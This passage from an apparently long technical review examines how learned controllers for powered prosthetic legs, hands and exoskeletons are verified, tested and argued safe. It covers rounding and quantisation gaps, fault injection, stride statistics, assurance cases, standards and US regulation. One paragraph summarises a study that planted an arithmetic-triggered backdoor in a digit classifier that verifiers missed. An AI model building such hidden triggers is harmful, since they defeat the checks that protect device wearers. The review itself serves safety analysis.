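| Use at home | Rare events and wear in daily life | Their causes, unless the device keeps detailed records |

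*Development of an Integrated Powered Hip and Microprocessor-Controlled Knee* describes staged testing of a prosthetic leg for people with amputations at the hip. The developers ran mechanical tests and then had able-bodied people walk on the leg before they judged it safe to test with amputees.

### From the verified network to the running program

Engineers typically train a network in one software package, export it to a file, verify the file and compile the network for the device. Each conversion can change what the network computes. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out that ONNX, the standard file format for verification, has no formal semantics, or exact mathematical definition of what each operation does. *TorchLean* (2026) proposes defining the network once, in the proof language Lean, and using that definition both to run the network and to verify it.

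Even a faithful copy computes slightly different numbers, because processors round. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps about seven significant digits. Just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), it can represent only every second whole number, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, gives 0 in single precision but 1 in 64-bit double precision. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

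In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built that sum into a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that one of the sum's two results switched on a backdoor that made the network's answers wrong. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tried reliably caught this, because a verifier that covers the network's exact output may not cover what a given processor computes. Another of their networks went from 0.11% to 98.11% correct when the same graphics processor handled ten images at a time instead of one, which changed the order of the additions.

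Someone has to plant such a backdoor, so it mainly concerns manufacturers who get a network from an outside supplier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false proofs about ordinarily trained image networks. In single precision, they appeared only for image changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. In 16-bit half precision, they appeared for changes thousands of times larger.

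The ankle network's last layer adds 32 products and a constant. A standard worst-case bound on the rounding error of such a sum is 33 × *u* × the sum of the terms' absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error of one operation. If the absolute values add up to 100°, the error is at most about 0.0002° in single precision and 1.6° in half precision, plus any error carried forward from earlier layers. Verifying the network against 23.99° instead of 24° would comfortably cover the single-precision error, but the half-precision error is large enough to need its own analysis.

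Storing the weights in fewer bits, known as quantisation, can also break a limit. After its second repair, the one-input network from the earlier sections has output weights of about 1.188 and −0.945, and it outputs exactly 24° at a shin angle of 60°. If the device stores weights in steps of 1/64, these become 1.1875 and −0.9375, and the output is

$$1.1875\times 60-0.9375\times 50=24.4°$$

The stored network exceeds the 24° limit even though the verified one meets it. Engineers should therefore verify the network with the weights the device will use, although *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that quantisation does not make verification easier.

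Compilers may also merge and reorder operations to save time. *ProCerDCL* (2026) describes a statistical check that runs the compiled network and a reference version on random inputs near a chosen input until it can bound how often they disagree, for instance at one in a thousand. The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way and does not prove the two versions equivalent.

Verifying the device's own code would settle whether the bounds hold there, but the tools are not ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of them and wrong answers for 3%. In one example, the function *x*/(1 + |*x*|) always rises with *x* in exact arithmetic. In single precision, however, raising *x* from 15 to about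 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A proof that squeezing harder never loosens a prosthetic hand's grip could fail on the device in the same way, though no wearer would feel the difference.

A final clip avoids most of these problems. Comparing two numbers involves no rounding, and single precision represents −14 and 24 exactly, so the clip keeps a command in range however inaccurate the network has become. For limits that a clip can't enforce, an engineer can at least feed the same recorded and extreme readings to the verified network and the device and compare the outputs.

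The program must also compute each command on time. At 100 commands a second, it has 10 ms for each, and some controllers resend the last command when the next one is late. A repeated command stays within both the range and the limit on change. But if the program stalls for 50 ms while the ankle should be turning at 325° per second, the command falls about 16° behind.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns robots run by large pretrained models, recommends measuring the whole delay on the deployment hardware, from the sensor reading to when the controller has its result. Timing only the network is enough to reject one that is too slow, but a fast network can still miss the deadline once the other delays are added. The paper judges the delay by its 95th percentile, which is too lenient for a prosthetic leg. A controller that only just passed could be late on 5% of its commands,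 which is five times a second at 100 commands a second. A prosthesis needs a bound on the longest delay, along with a watchdog, a separate timer that starts a fallback when commands stop arriving.

### Whether the joint follows the command

A PD loop pulls the joint like a spring, so the joint can swing past its target. For a joint with inertia *I* and no outside load, the overshoot after a sudden change of command is

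$$\text{overshoot}=e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}},\qquad \zeta=\frac{K_d}{2\sqrt{K_pI}}$$

as a fraction of the change, provided that ζ, the damping ratio, is below 1. Take the ankle loop from the first section, with a stiffness of 4 N·m per degree and damping of 0.1 N·m per degree per second, and suppose the foot and motor have an inertia of 0.1 kg·m². In radians, the stiffness is 229 and the damping 5.7, which makes ζ about 0.6 and the overshoot 9.6%. If the command jumps from 4° to 24°, the joint reaches 25.9°, although the command never leaves its range. Limiting the command to 2° per step, at 100 steps a second, cuts the overshoot to about 0.8°.

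The wearer's weight can push the joint much further. If a 75 kg person stands with their weight 12 cm in front of the ankle, their weight bends the joint with a torque of 75 × 9.8 × 0.12 = 88 N·m. The loop produces an equal torque only once the joint is 22° from the commanded angle. With a command of 10°, the ankle would bend to 32° before the torques balanced, unless it hit a hard stop first.

The wearer's muscles have a similar effect in an exoskeleton. Chavarrías and colleagues compared their learned knee controller with a conventional one in 1,000 simulated trials. The conventional controller, tuned for mild spasticity, overshot the target when spasticity was mild or absent. At the most severe level they modelled, it stopped 9.3° short, and the learned controller stopped 11.45° short. The motor and the wearer's reflexes both apply torque to the knee, so the motor's 100 N·m maximum does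 not bound the total.

An engineer can measure such errors on a bench by clamping the device, loading the joint with weights or a second motor, and sending commands at the edges of the range. The engineer has to record the joint's actual angle as well as the command. Majd and colleagues' walking test of the ankle's fixed range supports only the claim that the command is within limits. If the joint overshoots by 2° on the bench, the engineer can lower the upper limit on the command to 22°. This margin sacrifices some useful movement and covers only the loads applied on the bench.

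### Proofs and fault tests with a person in the loop

A closed-loop proof is meant to cover everything the joint could do. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists what such a proof needs, including the possible starting states, equations for how the state changes, the size of any disturbances, and the states to avoid. A verifier then computes which states the system can reach at each time step.

Suppose the command stays at 24°, the joint closes a fifth of the gap to the command in each time step, and the wearer can push it by up to 1° per step. If *e* is the furthest the joint can be beyond 24°, then

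$$e_{t+1}=0.8\,e_t+1$$

Starting from zero, *e* goes to 1°, 1.8° and 2.44°, and approaches 5° without passing it. The joint therefore never goes beyond 29°. If the wearer can push by 2° per step, the bound becomes 34°. The calculation is valid in both cases, so choosing the right bound requires knowing how hard the wearer can push.

A range of forces estimated from recordings of the wearer may not hold under a new controller. Gehlhar and colleagues designed their controller for a range estimated from one person's strides, but they recorded those strides with a different controller driving the leg. People adapt to a device, so the forces could fall outside that range under the new controller. They also modelled only the phases in which one foot is on the ground, assuming that the wearer can balance more independently when standing on her own foot.

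None of the studies described here proves a closed-loop bound for a learned controller while a person is wearing the device. The closest work concerns a single short movement, standing up in a powered leg brace. *Robust Control of the Sit-to-Stand Movement for a Powered Lower Limb Orthosis* (2018) addresses this movement and cites an analysis from the same year of the states it can reach.

Simulation also needs a model of the wearer, and even a good model can overestimate how well a controller will perform. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) compares simulated insulin control with a clinical trial. Blood glucose stayed in the safe range for an average of 93.49% and 79.46% of the time in the simulations, but only 66.18% in the trial. Patients in the trial spent about five times as much of their time outside the range as in the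 simulations with the higher average.

Another way to study the closed loop is fault injection, or causing faults on purpose. Abdelhady, Bulea and colleagues, in *Prediction Accuracy and Model Robustness of Neural Network-Based Ground Reaction Force Estimators*, added noise to the sensors of a simulated powered leg. Three types of network, trained on one able-bodied person's walking, estimated the force between foot and ground for the leg's controller. With one of them, the error in thigh angle rose from 1.0° without noise to 4.2° with moderate noise and 9.9° with strong noise. The error in hip position rose under strong noise even when the controller received the true force, so the networks were not the only cause.

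Naseri and colleagues injected faults into a powered knee while seven amputees, all wearing harnesses, walked on it. To make the faults realistic, they took the difference between the knee's settings for level ground and for a ramp, scaled it up gradually, and added it to the level-ground settings for 200 ms. Participants rated 202 of 1,118 faults (18%) as "large", meaning that they caused serious instability and a difficult recovery. Faults this short can therefore endanger a wearer.

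### How many strides are enough

Suppose a device walks *n* strides without a violation. If each stride has the same chance *p* of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives this result at least a 5% chance satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

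Ten minutes of walking at one stride a second is 600 strides. Even if none of them violates a bound, the violation rate could still be 3/600, or 0.5%. At that rate, someone who takes 3,000 strides a day would have 15 violations a day.

A claim of less than one violation a year requires a much longer walking test. A year at 3,000 strides a day is about 1.1 million strides, so the test needs three times as many, about 3.3 million, without a violation. At one stride a second, that takes about 910 hours. If one violation occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the total rises to about 1,440 hours.

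Such totals are impractical in a laboratory but feasible at home. Twenty people taking 3,000 strides a day would take 3.3 million in 55 days, though the device must log every violation for those strides to count as evidence. But the manufacturer needs good reason to think the device is safe before sending it home with them. A simulator can produce the same number of strides without risk to anyone, but the rule then bounds only the violation rate in the simulator.

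Counting strides matters only for what a clip can't guarantee, such as the joint's movement or the wearer's balance.

### Why strides are not independent trials

One person's successive strides share the same body, shoes, strap position and floor. If a fault appears only in people with a particular way of walking, someone who walks differently could take a million strides without triggering it.

If a controller fails for some people and never for others, each participant counts as one trial. A controller that works for all ten randomly chosen participants could still fail for 26% of people, since the chance of ten successes would then be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. By the same standard, a controller that works for one randomly chosen participant could fail for as many as 95%. The walking tests of the repaired ankle networks had a single participant, so they support almost no claim about other people,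 however many strides that person took.

Real faults usually depend on both the person and the situation, so the strength of the evidence lies between these extremes. A trial that divides 600 strides among ten people, several floors and several fittings of the device provides more evidence than a trial of 600 strides on one treadmill. The participants also have to resemble the people who will use the device.

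### Whom able-bodied volunteers represent

Researchers often test prostheses on able-bodied people wearing an adapter, like the bypass in the ankle tests. *State of the art of lower limb prosthesis simulators* (Neelen, van der Windt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies that used leg adapters, 35 of which tested a new control method. Adapters let researchers test more designs early, because ethical approval is quicker and far more people can take part. They also spare the few available amputees from repeated trials of early prototypes.

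However, an adapter lengthens one leg and adds weight, up to 1.9 kg in the below-knee adapters whose weight was reported. Each extra kilogram at the ankle raises the energy used in walking by 11% to 24%. In most above-knee adapters, the folded lower leg sticks out behind the wearer, which changes how the thigh swings. A controller that reads the thigh angle therefore receives different inputs than it would from an amputee.

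Volunteers also have muscles and joints that many amputees lack, so they may recover from an error that would make an amputee fall. But an awkward adapter could make a good controller look worse than it is. Without a direct comparison, an engineer can't tell which effect is larger.

*Transfemoral prosthetic simulators versus amputees* (Kobayashi, Jor and colleagues, 2024) compared ten people on above-knee adapters with ten amputees, at speeds of 2.0 to 5.5 km/h. In their review, Neelen and colleagues report that the two groups were similar in the length and timing of their steps but differed in the peak forces between foot and ground. They found only one other comparison of this kind, also for above-knee adapters, and identify a gap in the evidence for below-knee adapters, which the ankle tests used.

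Tests with amputees may still leave a gap, because the volunteers may be unusually capable. Naseri and colleagues accepted only people in the top two of the five mobility levels that US clinicians use. Participants also had to walk faster than 0.6 metres per second without support, and each had five practice sessions. The results may not apply to a new user or to someone who walks with a cane.

### Faults to provoke on purpose

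Ordinary walking may not produce a dangerous fault for months, so an engineer has to create the important ones deliberately. Few adapter studies have gone far beyond steady walking. Of the 51 with above-knee adapters in the review by Neelen and colleagues, only two added obstacles or simulated trips, and four included ramps. A test plan for a prosthesis might include these:

| Fault | How to provoke it | What to check |
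|---|---|---|
| Sensor loss | Unplug a motion sensor, freeze its reading or turn its strap | How soon the device notices, and what it commands until then |
| Electrode shift | Move the muscle sensors by a centimetre after calibration | Whether squeezing harder still closes the hand |
| Stumble | Catch the foot while the wearer is in a harness | Whether a limit blocks the torque needed to recover |
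| Slope | Have the wearer step onto a ramp | Whether the joint supports the first steps |
| Low battery | Power the device at its lowest permitted voltage | Whether the motor can still brake and hold the joint |

A frozen sensor is harder to detect than a missing one. Its reading stays inside the verified input region, so it passes a range check. The software also has to check whether the reading has stopped changing while the leg moves.

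When the battery is low, the motor can be too weak to carry out a correct command, as when a barrier filter commands more braking than the motor can supply. The engineer should test for this with a low battery and again with a hot motor, because many motor drivers reduce the current to prevent overheating.

Some powered knees detect a stumble and change their behaviour to help the wearer recover, as King and colleagues describe. The detector needs testing both with real stumbles and in ordinary walking, where a false alarm could itself upset the wearer's balance.

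Testers should also record whether each fault challenged the controller. *EAST* (2026) reports 1,600 simulated runs of AI-controlled robots with injected faults. In 699 runs the robot broke at least one safety requirement, and in 531 it faced the intended challenge and broke none. In the other 370 it broke none but never faced the challenge, so counting those runs as passes would overstate its safety. Similarly, unplugging a thigh sensor while the wearer stands still may show little about what would happen mid-stride.

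The number of test conditions grows quickly. Five faults, each tested at five phases of the stride and three levels of severity, make 75 conditions, and ten repeats of each make 750 trials. Even if a condition produces no failures in ten repeats, its true failure rate could be 26%. Tests that don't involve a person can be automated, which allows more repeats. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes software that injected faults into RAVEN II, a surgical research robot, and hardware added to start and stop the robot without an operator.

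*Fuzzing the brain* (2025) describes an automated search for inputs that make a learned model exceed the published safety limits of a stimulator that sends current into the nervous system. The search runs in simulation. The paper names hardware-in-the-loop testing as the next step, which means connecting the real device to a simulated environment so that its own electronics respond to each fault. A prosthesis developer could use the same approach to find the most dangerous of the 75 conditions, then try only those with a person in a harness, starting at the lowest severity.

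## Building the safety argument

Limits, proofs and test results need a written argument to connect them before they can show that a device is safe. This argument is called an assurance case, or safety case, and gives evidence for each step. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition under which a case covers only one stated use of a system in one stated environment. A case for using a prosthetic ankle on level floors therefore doesn't cover using it on stairs.

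### A case for the powered ankle

The case starts from the top claim that the ankle's commands cause a fall or a joint injury less often than an accepted rate. Suppose that rate is one such event per wearer in ten years, or one in about 11 million strides at 3,000 strides a day. According to Hawkins and colleagues, an accepted rate can come from the performance of an existing system, existing standards, or experts and users. The obvious comparison for the ankle is the rate of falls on an unpowered one, but the top claim counts only falls that a command caused. Identifying those falls requires a log of the ankle's commands as well as a record of falls.

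Six claims support the top one, and all of them have to hold:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limits are right | Hazard analysis, deliberate disturbances, clinicians' judgement | Weak | Few people tested, mostly on knees |
| Every command meets them | Reading the limiter's code, or a proof about the network | Strong | A proof stops at the edge of its input region |
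| The running code matches the checked code | Feeding both the same readings, timing on the device | Strong for a short limiter, moderate for a network | Rounding, compilers, late commands |
| The device follows the command | Bench measurements under load | Moderate | Loads that only a person applies |
| Faults lead to a safe state | Provoked faults | Moderate for the faults tried | Faults nobody thought of |
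| The evidence covers the intended wearers | Trials with similar people | Weak | Few volunteers, often able-bodied or unusually fit |

The engineer splits each claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle them. The claim that every command meets the limits depends on at least three smaller claims: the limiter is the last step before the motor driver, its output is in range for every input, and the stored limits are the approved ones. A code review can establish the first, and a check at start-up can establish the third. An engineer can establish the second for a fixed-range clip by testing every possible input, because a single-precision number has only 2³² bit patterns, about 4.3 billion. At a million tests a second, the device's own processor would finish in 72 minutes. Those tests run the compiled program, so they also support the claim about the running code. The limit on change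 takes two numbers, the request and the last command. Testing every pair at the same speed would take more than half a million years, so the engineer has to read the code or prove it correct.

Gaps can also open between claims that look sound separately. Suppose a clinician decides that the joint must not bend beyond 27°, and an engineer limits the commanded angle to 24°. In the earlier bench example, a 75 kg wearer could bend the joint 22° past its command, so the ankle could pass 27° even if every command stayed within its limit. The claim that the device follows the command closes this gap only if it includes the largest allowed overshoot, here 3°, and the load under which it holds.

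The claim about faults assumes that a safe state exists. If its network fails, a prosthetic ankle could hold the last commanded angle and act as a stiff spring, which may suit standing. But if the fault occurs in mid-swing with the foot pointing down, holding that angle could make the toes catch the floor. The safety case therefore needs a safe state for each phase of the stride, and evidence that the device can still detect the phase after the fault.

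### Harm within the limits

Most of the difficulty is in the claim that the limits are right. To support the top claim, it would have to mean that commands within the limits rarely hurt anyone. This is false in general for a range of −14° to 24°, which allows the foot to point fully down at heel strike. At best, this particular network rarely sends such a command at the wrong moment to these particular wearers. That depends on how the network behaves within the range, which fixed limits do not control.

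Evidence that badly timed commands within the limits rarely cause harm has to come from people wearing the device. Suppose the designer splits the accepted rate equally between faults and these commands, so that each may cause one event in 20 years of wear. By the rule of three from the previous section, showing with 95% confidence that the commands meet this rate takes about 60 years of wear without an event, such as 120 people for six months. A trial of that length would still miss joint damage that builds up over decades. Separate ranges for each phase of the stride would reduce what the trial has to establish, but the limiter would then have to identify the phase.

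### A verified network or an independent limiter

One design has the developer verify the network, then passes its commands on unchecked. The other uses an unverified network and has a simple limiter, running on a separate processor, correct every command.

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), makes the same distinction, between AI inside a safety function and ordinary safety functions around equipment that AI controls. A safety function keeps equipment in a safe state or returns it to one. A verified network with no limiter has to serve as its own safety function. According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards do not cover this use of AI, and some forbid it. With a limiter, the safety function is ordinary software, for which engineers have well-established methods.

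| Claim | Verified network | Independent limiter |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are right | No easier | No easier |
| Every command meets them | Needs a proof, valid only inside its region | Needs a few lines of code, valid for any reading |
| The running code matches | Must hold for the whole network | Must hold for the limiter only |
| The device follows the command | No easier | No easier |
| Faults lead to a safe state | Needs a fallback for readings outside the region | Bounds the command if the network fails, but not its timing |
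| The evidence covers the wearers | No easier | No easier |

For a fixed range or a limit on how much the output can change, the limiter is the better basis for the argument. Hawkins and colleagues likewise note that backup from non-learned components can reduce what the developer has to show about the network. Verification is more useful when the limit depends on what the wearer wants, as with the hand that opened under a harder squeeze. A designer can also use both a limiter and verification.

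The limiter's benefit depends on its failing independently of the network. Suppose the network sends an out-of-range command once in 10,000, and the limiter fails on one command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a bad command gets through once in 100 million. At 100 commands a second and eight hours of wear a day, that is about once every 35 days. But suppose 1% of the network's bad commands come from a fault that also disables the limiter, such as a drop in a shared power supply. Then about one command in a million gets through, or roughly three a day. An engineer would gain more by separating the power supplies than by making either part more reliable.

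Neither design determines what the limits should be or rules out harm from outputs within them. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on robots run by large pretrained models. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, they argue for separate guardrails and also that safety for such robots means more than satisfying physical constraints.

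### AMLAS

AMLAS, a University of York method from Hawkins and colleagues, covers the part of the safety case about the learned component. It has six stages, and each ends with a template argument that the developer fills in with evidence. The templates are diagrams that link every claim to the claims, evidence and assumptions beneath it. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies the method to a pedestrian-braking system for cars and counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process.

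In the first stage, the developer decides which of the device's safety requirements the network must meet and which other parts, such as the limiter, must meet. In the second, the developer makes the network's requirements measurable, for instance by setting a maximum error in ankle angle at heel strike. The third stage is a check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so a developer would have to justify a data set without slow walkers or ramps. In the fourth, the developer trains and tests the network and records the reasons for each design choice. The fifth requires at least one test or proof for every requirement, carried out independently of the developers. In the last stage, the developer tests the network inside the whole device, monitors whether the assumptions hold during use, and plans for the wrong outputs the network is likely to produce.

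AMLAS explicitly assumes that the device's safety requirements are correct, and leaves that assumption to be justified in the safety case for the whole device. It therefore gives little help in showing that the limits are right. Its guidance on proofs is more demanding. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little about how a network performs in rain from a proof that covers tiny pixel changes to one image. The ankle study's proofs have the same weakness, because their radius has no stated unit.

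Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, note that regulators devised their frameworks for software that follows written rules. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* gives manufacturers considerations specific to health care to read alongside AMLAS.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system trained by reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is already high, and retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each. Across the 984,269 decision points in the data, human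 clinicians made one of these decisions 21,489 times, the original system recommended one 20,079 times, and the retrained system did so 18,929 times.

The penalty removed only about 6% of the original system's hazardous recommendations. A limiter could override all of them if the four definitions are right, which is doubtful. One hazard was giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Clinicians had done this at 54% of the points where pressure was low, and Festor and colleagues suggest the clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. In those patients, a limiter would have forced unnecessary treatment. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

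### What the standards ask

Several standards bear on the ankle's case, and few of them have caught up with learned software:

| Standard | Current edition | What it asks of a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, risk management for medical devices | 2019 | The same as of any device: find the hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep monitoring in use |
| ISO/TS 24971-2, its machine-learning companion | First edition, June 2026 | No new requirements, but guidance on data, bias, testing and retraining |
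| IEC 62304, medical device software | 2006, amended in 2015 | The same planning, design, testing and change control as other software |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI | First edition, January 2024 | No requirements, but a description of risks and methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | In preparation | Requirements, in Part 1 |

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and makes the manufacturer's top management responsible for the policy that determines which risks are acceptable. Setting the accepted rate in the ankle's top claim is a decision about acceptable risk.

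The companion that ISO (2026) published in June applies to the ankle network, since it excludes only large language models and generative AI. The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote in February, advises manufacturers to set the acceptance criteria before development, because test results could otherwise influence them. For example, if a team measures an average error of 2° and then sets the limit at 2°, the network is certain to pass. The draft also recommends that the risk team include people who understand machine learning and people who know how clinicians will use the device. For the ankle, the second group would include a prosthetist.

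To assign software a safety class, IEC 62304 assumes that the software will fail and considers what harm would follow. The Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, describes draft wording for the second edition that takes protection outside the software into account, which favours measures such as a current limit in the motor driver. The standard's requirement for a detailed design of each software unit fits a neural network less well, since nobody designs the individual weights. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reported that the revision would replace the three classes with two levels and extend the scope to AI. In July 2026, the Johner Institute expected another committee draft before publication, which might come as late as 2029.

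TR 5469 includes a clause on using a supervision function to keep a system within safe limits, as the ankle's limiter does. Its successor covers the same arrangement. Its Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for ordinary safety functions around AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German standards project. Part 3 will give examples, and comments on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

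*Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) describes a perspective article in *npj Health Systems* that recommends safety checks throughout the life of healthcare robots run by large pretrained models. The article treats encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs as mandatory, and recommends that testers try to trick the model with misleading text, images and audio. Such tests have little bearing on a network that reads forty motion signals. The security measures matter because anyone who can rewrite the stored range can defeat the clip, so the ankle's safety case should include evidence that only authorised people can change the limits.

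### Objections to assurance cases

Critics object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. The people who write a case usually want the device approved, so they may collect support for each claim and stop when they have enough. A tidy diagram of the case can then make a weak argument look complete.

One reply is that a written argument is easier to attack. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, which found that documenting a case "helps expose existing implicit assumptions". A mismatch like the one between the clinician's 27° and the engineer's 24° can stay hidden until someone writes both claims side by side.

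Another response is to have people other than the developers look for failures. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle. A separate team wrote the verification plan and kept it from the developers. The requirements were that the vehicle reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

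| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' general tests, 500 runs | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' tests starting near the obstacle, 250 runs | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of general tests, but the separate team found that it missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, a weakness the developers' tests had not revealed. The result for reaching the goal is not conclusive, because 57.6% in 250 runs is compatible with a true rate above 60%. The developers' 60.2% is also compatible with a true rate below 60%.

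The example also contains mistakes that the process did not catch. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests compared it with an average. That average was 15.9, which is possible even if many missions took more than 20 steps. The published formulas for a further check by computer also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that only the printed version is wrong, but the same mistake in a real safety argument could lead to a valid proof of the wrong property. Reviewers therefore have to compare each piece of evidence with the exact wording of its claim.

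The other main objection is that nobody can say how much confidence to place in a safety case. *E-LENS* (2025) cites a definition of confidence as certainty that the case is well structured and correct, and notes that analysts can assess the uncertainty in words or in numbers. Numbers are easy to combine. If each of the ankle's six claims is 95% likely to be true, and the claims are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or 74%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap. But the initial numbers are hard to justify, because no measurement shows that a claim such as "the limits are right" is 95% likely to be true.

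Small doubts also matter more as the accepted rate gets lower. Suppose the case supports the rate of one event in 11 million strides, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error and the true rate is one in 10,000. The expected rate is then

$$0.99\times\frac{1}{11{,}000{,}000}+0.01\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\approx\frac{1.1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is about twelve times the accepted rate. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

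Defenders of assurance cases can answer that a second, separate line of evidence reduces this doubt with little extra testing. AMLAS allows tests and proofs to support the same requirement. If the true rate were one in 10,000 strides, a supervised trial of 23,000 strides, which one person takes in about eight days, would have a 90% chance of producing at least one event. A trial without an event would cut the 1% doubt to about 0.1% and the expected rate to about twice the accepted rate. The trial can reveal only errors that occur in its wearers' ordinary walking, so it has to include the slopes, speeds and kinds of wearer that the case covers.

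## What regulators ask for, and what happens when the controller changes

A manufacturer may not have to show a regulator its safety argument before selling the device. In the United States, this depends on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies the device, and the rules are less strict for a powered ankle than for a powered exoskeleton.

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices are subject only to general requirements. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Most class III devices need FDA approval before sale. For many class II devices, the manufacturer instead sends the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

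| Device | US class | Notification before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or powered hand sold as a component | I | Exempt |
| Preassembled leg prosthesis | II | Exempt |
| Arm with a powered elbow or shoulder that powers more than two movements at once | II | Required |
| Leg exoskeleton for paralysed or weakened limbs | II | Required |
| Instruments for the da Vinci surgical robot | II | Required |

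The entry for components comes from eCFR's *External limb prosthetic component*, which also exempts them from the FDA's quality-management rules, except those on records and complaint files. A company that sells a powered ankle as a component might therefore never have to show the FDA any evidence about its neural network.

Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 890*, a copy of the current rules, sets out the exemption's limits. A manufacturer must still notify the FDA if the device has a different intended use from others of its type, or if it works by a "different fundamental scientific technology". One example in the rule is a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade. It is unclear whether a learned controller counts as a different technology. The motor, battery and sensors are the same as in an ankle with hand-written rules, but the commands come from fitted weights that nobody chose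 individually. A manufacturer in doubt can ask the FDA for its view before selling the device.

When the same ankle is sold as part of a preassembled leg prosthesis, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) puts it in class II instead. It is still exempt from notification, but not from the quality-management rules.

A prosthetic arm's regulatory class depends on how many powered movements it has, not on whether it uses muscle signals. A muscle-controlled hand sold alone is a class I component, even if its grip loosens when the wearer squeezes harder. The class II rule for arms covers only non-implanted controls, so it does not cover the Utah hand, which connects to nerves through an implant. 510k Database's *FDA Product Code PAE* lists only the DEKA arm under the code for multi-joint arms controlled by muscle signals. The FDA authorised it in May 2014 after 693 days, according to Innolitics'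 *DEKA Arm System* (2014).

### What the special controls require

The special controls for leg exoskeletons, which FindLaw reproduces in full, include evidence for each of the three safety claims:

| Claim | Evidence the rule requires |
|---|---|
| The command is within limits | Software verification, validation and hazard analysis |
| The device moves within limits | Bench and durability tests, simulated use under worst-case conditions, and checks on the accuracy of safeguards |
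| The person is safe | Clinical testing that records adverse events and considers supervision, obstacles and terrain, plus training for the clinician, wearer and companion |

The rule sets no maximum torque, speed or failure rate, and it requires no proof about a network's outputs. It uses "software verification" in the broad engineering sense of checking that software meets its specification, which a manufacturer can do with tests and code reviews.

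A proof could still help meet the requirement on worst-case conditions. A test engineer would probably try a heavy wearer, a steep ramp and a low battery. But the worst input for a network may be an unremarkable combination of readings, like the camera images that made the colonoscopy policies turn towards a wall. A verifier can find such combinations, but it can't find the worst case for the motor or the wearer.

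The rule for powered arms is similar, but also requires tests of any force sensors and hand release button. The button matters for a learned controller because it lets the wearer open the hand without relying on the network. The rule also requires a warning against activities, such as driving, that may put the user at greater risk.

The 2023 clearance of a Wandercraft walking exoskeleton for rehabilitation clinics shows what manufacturers cite in practice. The summary by Innolitics (2023) lists software validation under IEC 62304, discussed in the previous section, and electrical safety under the US version of IEC 60601-1. Both standards would apply equally to a conventional controller.

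### Guidance on AI and surgical robots

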